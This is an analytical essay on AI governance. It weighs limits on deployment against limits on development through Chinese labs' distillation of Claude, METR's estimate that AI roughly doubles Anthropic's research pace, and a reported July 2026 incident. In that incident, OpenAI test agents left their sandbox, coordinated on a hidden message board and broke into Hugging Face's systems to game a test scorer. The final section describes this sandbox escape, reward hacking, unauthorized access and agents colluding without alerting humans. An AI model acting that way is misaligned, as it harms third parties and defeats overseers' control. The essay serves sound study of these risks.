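Copied answers are valuable because they help make up for a weakness in reinforcement learning. With GRPO, the training method that DeepSeek published, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at each problem. It will get at least one right answer on only 1.6% of the problems, and the computing spent on the rest is wasted. If the model first trains on a stronger model's solutions and this raises its success rate to one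 in ten, that share rises to 81%.

### What the American companies disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, in a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare described.

| Laboratory | Disclosure or period | Exchanges with Claude |
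|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million |

By September, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic was accusing seven China-based laboratories, including Xiaomi, of harvesting its models' outputs. The report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, puts Alibaba's campaign at more than 151 million exchanges from May onward. Google and OpenAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies in February.

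Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to its February account, the laboratories got access through resellers that spread requests across large numbers of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency and other US agencies later accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in an advisory on September 8.

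The companies have mostly kept quiet. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared. The latter article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder." According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the government advisory as groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate when a company uses it on its own models,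 but the two sides disagree about using it on the models of a competitor that has forbidden it.

### How much copying helps

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It has an interest in saying so, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 has the cleanest comparison between reinforcement learning and copying a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek tried both methods on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought the model's score on a difficult high-school mathematics competition to 47%. Training the same model instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, brought it to 73% with much less computing. But the Qwen model was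 far weaker than R1. A laboratory whose model is already close to Claude has less to gain from each of Claude's answers, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The laboratories' behavior suggests that they find the outputs useful. When Anthropic released a new Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on more effective safeguards against distillation. That is some evidence that losing this source of data can delay a model, though it comes from one anonymous person, and a shortage of chips may also have contributed.

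Copying is cheap. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 26 billion tokens and, at $25 per million, cost $650,000. Training on them would not take many chips. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so one pass through the data would take 6 × 37 billion × 26 billion operations, or about 5.8 × 10^21. The 760 H100s that a data center can rent out without a license could do that in less than six hours, or in a few days if the developer made several passes and used its chips inefficiently.

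Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because copying at scale requires advanced chips. By this estimate, the argument is wrong for the basic method. It is more plausible for reinforcement learning, where the student model has to attempt each practice problem many times, and for the pre-training a laboratory must do before it has a student model worth training. Restrictions on chips and restrictions on copying therefore each have to work on their own, and a tight limit on chips makes copying more attractive.

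### When limiting use limits development

A provider of hosted access can close a customer's account, but it cannot take back answers the customer has already saved. If another company then trains a model on those answers, the provider has helped spread the means to build AI by selling access to use it.

This blurs the distinction between development and deployment that Cottier's two claims rely on. Refusing service in China, checking customers' identities and looking for suspicious patterns in their requests all limit deployment, but their purpose here is to slow rival developers, and they do if the account of Z.AI's delay is right. Someone who believes the progress claim and wants to restrict only development would still have to restrict some kinds of use.

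The restrictions also affect other people. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because distillers most often exploited those routes. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. Outside safety researchers are likely to be among those who find it harder to get access, a drawback to weigh against whatever the measures gain by slowing followers.

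Distillation is only a minor problem for the claim about progress, because training on a rival's outputs speeds up followers but does little to advance the frontier.

### What more efficient training does to the limits

Restrictions on chips and copying work against a steady fall in the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues illustrate their access and performance effects with three developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. The large investor reaches a new ability first, and has moved on to others by the time the company, and eventually the individual, can afford it. The idea goes back to *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

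The length of the wait depends on how fast efficiency improves. The 50-fold fall in compute that Mertens and colleagues found for a modest test score works out at about fivefold a year. With chips that become about 30% more cost-effective annually, a dollar of training buys roughly 6.5 times as much each year. That may be too optimistic for abilities near the frontier, where better methods have counted for less, so a lower figure of 3.9 (threefold from methods) is worth trying too. If a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's budget, and efficiency improves *g*-fold a year for both of them, the follower reaches an ability

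*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

years after the leader.

Suppose that a new ability costs $1 billion to train today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $1 million | Extra wait if a follower's compute halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9-fold | 20 months | 5.1 years | 6 months |
| 6.5-fold | 15 months | 3.7 years | 4 months |

By the time the company spending $100 million can buy what the leader's $1 billion buys today, the leader's $1 billion will buy what $10 billion would buy today. If the leader has also doubled its spending every year, it will be even further ahead.

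The last column shows that a chip restriction can keep followers a few months further behind for as long as it lasts, but they still reach the same capabilities. By the same formula, Moonshot's forecast of a six-month delay roughly matches a loss of between half and three-fifths of its compute, which is believable for a laboratory that trains mostly on overseas chips but has some alternatives at home.

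The same formula applies to copying. If distillation let a follower use a third of the compute it would otherwise need, it would save seven to ten months, more than enough to offset the delay from losing half its chips. Nobody has measured how much compute distillation actually saves, even for Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 much sooner than general progress in efficiency can explain.

Pilz and colleagues also describe tasks with a ceiling, beyond which a better model makes no practical difference. Followers eventually reach that ceiling, and the leader's advantage runs out. If a dangerous ability has such a ceiling, the leader can only use the time before others reach it to prepare defenses, for example by finding and fixing software flaws that a weaker model could later exploit. For some dangers, such as biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a better model would provide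 an adequate defense.

### Fewer rivals or a harder race

The strongest argument that these limits reduce misalignment risk is that fewer companies would be able to build very powerful systems when the first ones appear. But so far the measures have only delayed Chinese developers, and a delay of a few months helps only if somebody uses the extra time.

A longer lead would help most if the leading American companies agreed to pause for six months, because a rival nine months behind could not overtake them in that time. Without such an agreement, Moonshot's delays do little to relieve the pressure on the leaders, because they are mostly racing each other.

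The limits may also make it harder for governments to reach an agreement. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the rule took effect. A joint pause would need cooperation from China, whose companies the United States is trying to hold back. A laboratory with less compute and a late product also has more reason to skimp on safety testing, which takes chips and time.

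The effect on Chinese chip-making could outlast all of this. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that domestic chips were taking over the Chinese market as the country sought independence from foreign suppliers. ByteDance and Tencent had American permission to buy H200s, reportedly up to 100,000 each, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. China would probably have built up its own chip industry anyway, but every new restriction gives Chinese laboratories another reason to buy domestic chips, even while those chips are worse.

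A supplier can take back rented chips. As long as Moonshot trains on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, the United States has some chance of seeing a very large training run and cutting it off. It would have no such influence over a run on Chinese chips in China. Cutting off the rentals in 2026 would use up some of that influence, perhaps years before anyone builds a system dangerous enough to justify using it. But waiting does nothing to slow Chinese developers, and the influence will shrink anyway as their own chips improve.

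The measures also affect misuse, because they restrict companies that release weights anyone can download, such as Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls have to take effect before developers publish their weights. A chip restriction can't recall Kimi K3, but if it delays K4 by six months, criminals who rely on downloadable models will get the upgrade six months later. Limiting development here may reduce misuse by small groups more than it reduces misalignment, because it slows companies that release their weights, while the companies most likely to build the first dangerously misaligned system keep all their chips.

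## Anthropic's use of its own models for AI research

American chip controls don't restrict the leading developers, who can use their newest models for AI research before anyone else has them. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code and set up experiments, including some versions that are never released to the public. If this help makes the next model arrive sooner, then using AI has sped up its development without spreading either access to models or the means to build them.

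The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and accepts no payment for doing so. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

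METR had access from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They did not try the unreleased models themselves and, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), never asked to.

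Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One assumption behind Cottier's worry about short timelines is that safety research does not speed up along with everything else, and the check could have helped test it.

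Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a convenient reason for a company with competitors, and outsiders can't check it. But it also fits Cottier's claim about progress, which assumes that knowledge of methods speeds up whoever receives it. The size of the effect depends on who that is. The leading laboratories probably learned little from DeepSeek's publications, whereas OpenAI and Google could apply Anthropic's methods at the frontier immediately.

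### The measure and the estimates

METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many benchmarks into a single score. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen before:

relative pace = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year earlier

Unreleased models also count, and METR could place them on the same timeline as public ones by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees got access.

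| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how much credit a model gets for solving the hardest tasks, produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark evidence by itself is compatible with almost no acceleration.

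METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the figure for the whole field could be the misleading one.

The overall judgment of about two also draws on the redacted evidence, and the team was not unanimous, but Anthropic's own numbers were close to it. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speedup from AI as significant but short of double. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*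 (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Someone who watched only public releases could have missed all this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the public models alone were consistent with one sudden jump and no change in pace before or after it, but that the internal models rule this out.

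### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster pace began. It is much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout, so this finding does not show that the company could have made the same progress without new chips.

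At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9. If AI supplied 80% of that, it added 0.72, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a speedup from AI of about 1.6. The same steps for the other estimates give:

| Relative pace | Added by AI | Pace without AI | Speedup from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
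| 2.9 | 1.52 | 1.38 | 2.10 |

On the main estimate, Anthropic makes as much progress in seven and a half months as it would in a year without AI. On the lowest estimate, this takes eleven months. METR gave the 80% figure together with its judgment that the pace had roughly doubled, so applying it to the other rows is questionable. If the pace had hardly changed, there would be less reason to credit AI with any of the small increase.

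*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does a similar calculation. Starting from a doubled pace, it estimates that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 at under 4%. All the forecasters now think a system able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The METR assessment was the biggest reason for the change, so these forecasts are not independent evidence for its figures.

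Testimony from Anthropic's staff points the same way but is hard to use. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that automated research posed very little risk. That survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

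### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a company whose researchers work twice as fast does not improve its models twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and AI has so far helped mainly with the algorithms. Let *s* be the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and *m* the factor by which algorithmic progress has sped up. Then

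relative pace = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*

Doubling the pace requires *m* to be 3 if *s* is one half, or 2.5 if *s* is two-thirds. Cotra gives the same range.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter about equally, so that

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling algorithmic progress then takes nine times the labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup, Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times. The labor needed keeps rising as researchers use up the easier ideas, so Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

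That is close to the 12 that staff reported, and Cotra finds the match surprising. But it is weak confirmation, because the required labor is very sensitive to the assumed speedup from AI. With *s* at one half and before any adjustment for harder ideas, a speedup of 1.61 requires about five times the labor, while a speedup of 1.08 requires only a third more. We can't determine which speedup is right from a poll answered with emoji.

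Because of the square root, a large change in daily work can produce a modest change in the pace of AI. A dangerous feedback loop, known as recursive self-improvement, could still occur, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The loop speeds up if each new model adds help faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, and otherwise it fades.

### Doubts about the cause

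Anthropic's models may have started to improve faster because the company began to benefit from large-scale reasoning training, a year after OpenAI did, rather than because of AI assistance. In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, that the industry's frontier had already doubled its pace once, in mid-to-late 2024. That change came from OpenAI's models and coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when coding agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a very similar one in late 2025.

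METR partly agrees, since it allows that other factors played a large role in late 2025. The two accounts differ over what has kept the pace high since then. METR found that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a one-time jump, but this fits both accounts, because nostalgebraist also describes a lasting change, to a steeper straight line. Only a further rise in the pace would clearly favor AI assistance, and one year of data from one company is too little to show that. If nostalgebraist is right about the whole increase, AI's contribution in the table above falls to zero.

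The tasks AECI covers are another source of doubt, because they are well specified and a program or a language model can grade them. Reinforcement learning suits such work because training needs a clear signal of success. It is much less suited to choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on longer and more open-ended tasks than those in METR's older tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results. Models asked to design new evaluations of AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models asked to score philosophical arguments did worse than people.

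These weaknesses limit AI working alone more than AI assisting a researcher. A person can choose the direction and leave the coding to Claude, which is roughly the arrangement Anthropic's staff described. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers did report "signs of life."

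The loop could still stop if compute stopped growing, because some improvements to algorithms pay off only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If much of past algorithmic progress was of this kind, it depended on growing compute, and a company whose compute stopped growing would find fewer such gains however many AI researchers it had. Davidson thinks the effect is real but probably small, because companies seem to measure their progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time.

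METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, interprets METR as seeing no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so readers have to take this finding on trust more than most of the others. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, had argued in March that AI speeds up AI research but will not cause a sudden takeoff. METR's assessment is compatible with both that view and the AI Futures Project's forecasts of much faster progress.

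### When use is an input to development

If METR is roughly right, Anthropic's acceleration does not contradict the progress claim as Cottier worded it, because the claim compares spreading the means to build AI with spreading access to use it, and the acceleration involved neither. But it does undermine the distinction between building and using AI, on which the claim depends. Cottier lists talent as an input to development, and a model that writes a researcher's experiments does part of the researcher's work, so running the model counts as development as much as hiring does.

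How much the use of AI speeds up its progress depends on who the user is. A law firm that uses Claude to summarize contracts contributes only by paying Anthropic, while a laboratory with a large cluster that uses Claude to test training methods contributes directly. Giving a better model to a hundred more researchers at such a laboratory might advance the frontier more than giving it to a million office workers.

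However, little of this second kind of access is left to spread. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, so their researchers benefit from Anthropic's best model only to the extent that it is better than theirs. Lambert saw two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating their hold on the best models and the resources to build the next ones. AI-assisted research strengthens that position because the developer of the best model can use it first.

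The progress claim holds for ordinary customers, apart from the money they pay, but not for well-equipped developers. Neither result gives much support to Cottier's advice. Limiting the spread of development would not have prevented Anthropic's acceleration, because Anthropic already had everything it needed. Limiting the public's access would have slowed Anthropic only by reducing its revenue.

### What outside developers gain

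Nobody has a good measurement of how much coding models help people outside the leading laboratories. In an experiment METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI. METR began a second experiment with newer tools that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues consider its data unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). More and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps these programmers most, so their absence makes the benefit look too small. The researchers also struggled to measure how much time participants spent working when they ran several agents at once.

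Outsiders would probably gain less than Anthropic does, even from the same model. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users. A laboratory can have many copies of a model try ideas in parallel, while a small company has to limit its spending.

How far the lead grows depends on how much of the benefit outsiders get. If the leader improves at a pace *L* and a follower at a pace *F*, the follower's lag grows each year by

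12 × (*L* − *F*) / *L* months

Take METR's main estimate for the leader, and assume that the follower would match the leader's pace if neither had help from AI.

| Share of AI's help that the follower also gets | Lag grows per year, at a pace of 1.9 | Lag grows per year, at a pace of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 0.9 months |
| Half | 2.3 months | 0.4 months |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Withholding a developer's newest model does not push followers into the first row, because they keep the models they already had and can also use substitutes. Cloutier and colleagues judged in August that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. A follower with either model probably gets a good part of the help, so withholding would widen the lead by perhaps a couple of months a year if METR's main estimate is right,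 and hardly at all if the lowest one is. It would also stop followers from copying the new model's answers, which might matter more.

Public data show no steady widening of the gap between open and closed models so far. Raschka finds that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed models at its release, Kimi K3 95 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. These figures cover only released models, so if companies use their best models internally for longer before releasing them, their real lead could grow even as the measured gap shrinks.

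A possible benefit of a longer lead is that the leader can take more precautions, as in the race model that Bostrom and colleagues proposed. But withholding a model mainly holds back smaller developers, and Anthropic's closest rivals have models of their own.

### Are open-weight models beside the point?

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that if the main danger is AI that improves itself, restricting what the public can download may do little about it. The author discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models, and so has a financial interest in the conclusion.

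The post argues that self-improvement requires a very large amount of compute and a model good enough to do AI research over long periods. Current open-weight models are not good enough, and the developers who would have to rely on them lack the compute. The models inside frontier companies are far ahead, and the gap is probably growing. The post therefore calls for a government-enforced halt to frontier development, which it says does not require a ban on open-weight models.

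The part of the argument about compute is less secure than it looks. In Cotra's formula, a laboratory with the same labor as the leader but one twenty-fifth of its experiment compute makes algorithmic progress at a fifth of the leader's pace. If AI then multiplies each laboratory's labor by nine, progress triples at both, so a shortage of chips doesn't reduce the proportional speedup from AI. The argument holds only if experiments set a hard limit and extra labor soon stops helping. That is quite plausible for a small laboratory. The Anthropic researcher who used to skip experiments for lack of time worked at a company with plenty of chips, but a team with few chips would soon have more ideas than it could test.

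The post cites METR's assessment as evidence that the gap is widening. The figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for the whole field suggest that Anthropic is pulling ahead. However, METR's own explanations for the difference would weaken that inference, and Raschka's public figures do not support it.

A downloadable model that could do a leading laboratory's research would probably arrive months after the laboratory had such a model of its own. The laboratory would have used its model during those months, so any loop of AI speeding up AI research would already have begun there, and restricting the download could not delay it.

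Once open-weight models are capable enough at AI research, every organization with enough compute could try using them for it, including organizations that take fewer precautions. A ban on downloads would not fully prevent this, because the knowledge can leak. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a system able to replace its researchers in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

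On the risk claim, this case favors Cottier if "deployment" means access for outsiders, because limits on customers do not affect internal use. The claim is harder to support if deployment also includes internal use. A rule that limited how much research a company could delegate to its own models, or that required outside evaluators to approve a new model before staff could use it, would then count as a restriction on deployment, and it would act directly on the process most likely to produce a misaligned system.

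## The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's models

A model that a company uses only internally can still harm people outside the company. In July 2026, during a security test at OpenAI, AI agents left their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. No person directed the attack. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The intrusion is therefore the most direct test so far of the risk claim, which is Cottier's view that limiting the spread of deployment does less to reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

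### From the first warning to the disclosure

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some may have no solution.

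Agents stuck on such tasks found one another through an improvised message board on one of OpenAI's internal servers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include the check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

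| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents during a training run |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and the internet |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security team responds to an outage and later clears the board without realizing what it was |
| July 8 | Agents in the ExploitGym test set up a new board |
| July 11–13 | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems until the company locks them out |
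| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own models, and says so publicly the next day |

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the attacker had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Its log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. Between July 13 and 19, agents also attacked OpenAI's own networks and gained full control of a research cluster.

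*OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reported on July 22 that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model. A week later, OpenAI (2026) said the unreleased model was an internal research prototype that had since been deactivated. Some people had assumed it was OpenAI's next flagship. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the activity to the prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

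Most of the independent evidence about the agents' motives comes from Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which left out the warnings in training and the later attack on OpenAI itself. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them about the agents, some of which were copies of itself.

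### What limits on customers could have done

Restricting customers' access would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was running the test itself. No customer could use the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to customers, but for the test OpenAI had switched off the filters that block their dangerous hacking requests.

Customers were using a safer setup than OpenAI's researchers. After the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce how often it tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym by more than 100-fold. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on this test. The company says its monitors as of late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved them by then with the benefit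 of hindsight.

Customers' use can still cause harm despite such protections, because customers use the models so much more. Suppose an unprotected agent attempts a break-in once in 1,000 hard security tasks, and a protected one once in 100,000. A test with 20,000 unprotected agents, each doing one task, would produce 20 attempts. Customers using protected agents would produce as many after two million similar tasks. Most customers don't ask for such tasks, but a popular product could still reach two million of them. Limits on customers would then reduce the risk from misalignment, even though they were irrelevant in July.

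The incident supports one reading of the risk claim, that limits on deployment do less against misalignment than against misuse. It gives less support to the other reading, that limits on development would do more, because keeping the means of development from spreading to other companies would have made no difference, as with Anthropic's faster research.

Restricting development could help in the longer run by limiting how many companies run such tests. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-weight ones, will soon have similar abilities. By August, every major AI laboratory had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

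The most direct remedy would have been a rule about internal use, such as a requirement that developers monitor their own tests at least as closely as they monitor customers. Whether that counts as a limit on deployment is partly a legal question. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, examined more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Regulators might therefore be able to govern internal use through laws that people usually read as rules about products.

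### Seeking a score or seeking power

Those who find the incident only mildly alarming emphasize the agents' goal. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* relays the view that the models were "means-misaligned" but not "ends-misaligned", meaning that they used forbidden methods to pursue the goal OpenAI had given them and had no other goal. They were loose on the internet for days and, as far as anyone knew, only looked for test answers. OpenAI's first statement also described them as fixed on "a rather narrow testing goal". Cheating to raise a score is an old problem in AI, known as reward hacking.

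The circumstances were also unusual, because the test was about hacking, OpenAI had relaxed the models' restrictions, and many of the tasks were impossible. Scott Alexander lists similar mitigating factors in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, but argues that the attack is still a textbook case of misalignment. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI system told to make paperclips converts the whole world into them. That system also does what it was told, and it seeks power only because power helps it make paperclips.

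Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions allowed the agents to get each answer only by exploiting one specific flaw, and warned that any other approach would fail. Alexander had earlier supposed that nobody told the agents not to hack other companies for the answers. The instructions may not have mentioned other companies, but the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% took part. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

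The disagreement is easier to settle if we compare the agents' behavior with what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. According to this theory, capable agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, preserving themselves and resisting correction, because these help with almost any final goal.

The agents acquired resources. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. It found that 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and that 66 also showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI also reported that some agents stopped working on their tasks and began collecting access that might be useful to the group.

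The agents showed little sign of self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or make them fail, because the results would help the others. It is hard to say whether they would have resisted correction, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop them during the attack. Many of them shut down at once on July 12, apparently because of some outside process, but they had no warning to react to.

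The reassuring account, that each agent cared only about its own score, doesn't easily explain why some volunteered to sacrifice theirs. OpenAI suspects that training some agents to work in teams taught them to cooperate without permission. Developers increasingly use one model to monitor another, and a monitor that treats the model it watches as a teammate would be of little use. But agents also refused to take part, vetoed one another's plans and got in one another's way, so they were not a single system with a single aim.

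The July attack's relevance to existential risk depends on how far the behavior would extend. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defenses establishes. The attack is good evidence for a weak version, in which agents take access that belongs to others when it seems useful for the task, but it is not evidence that a more capable model would try to disempower humanity.

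The attack was therefore misaligned power-seeking in a limited sense. The agents gained unauthorized access in order to cheat the scorer, a goal OpenAI did not intend, but they did not seek power for its own sake. This is only partly reassuring, because the resources an agent has reason to take depend on its capability and the difficulty of its task, and both are increasing.

### When hosted models refused to help

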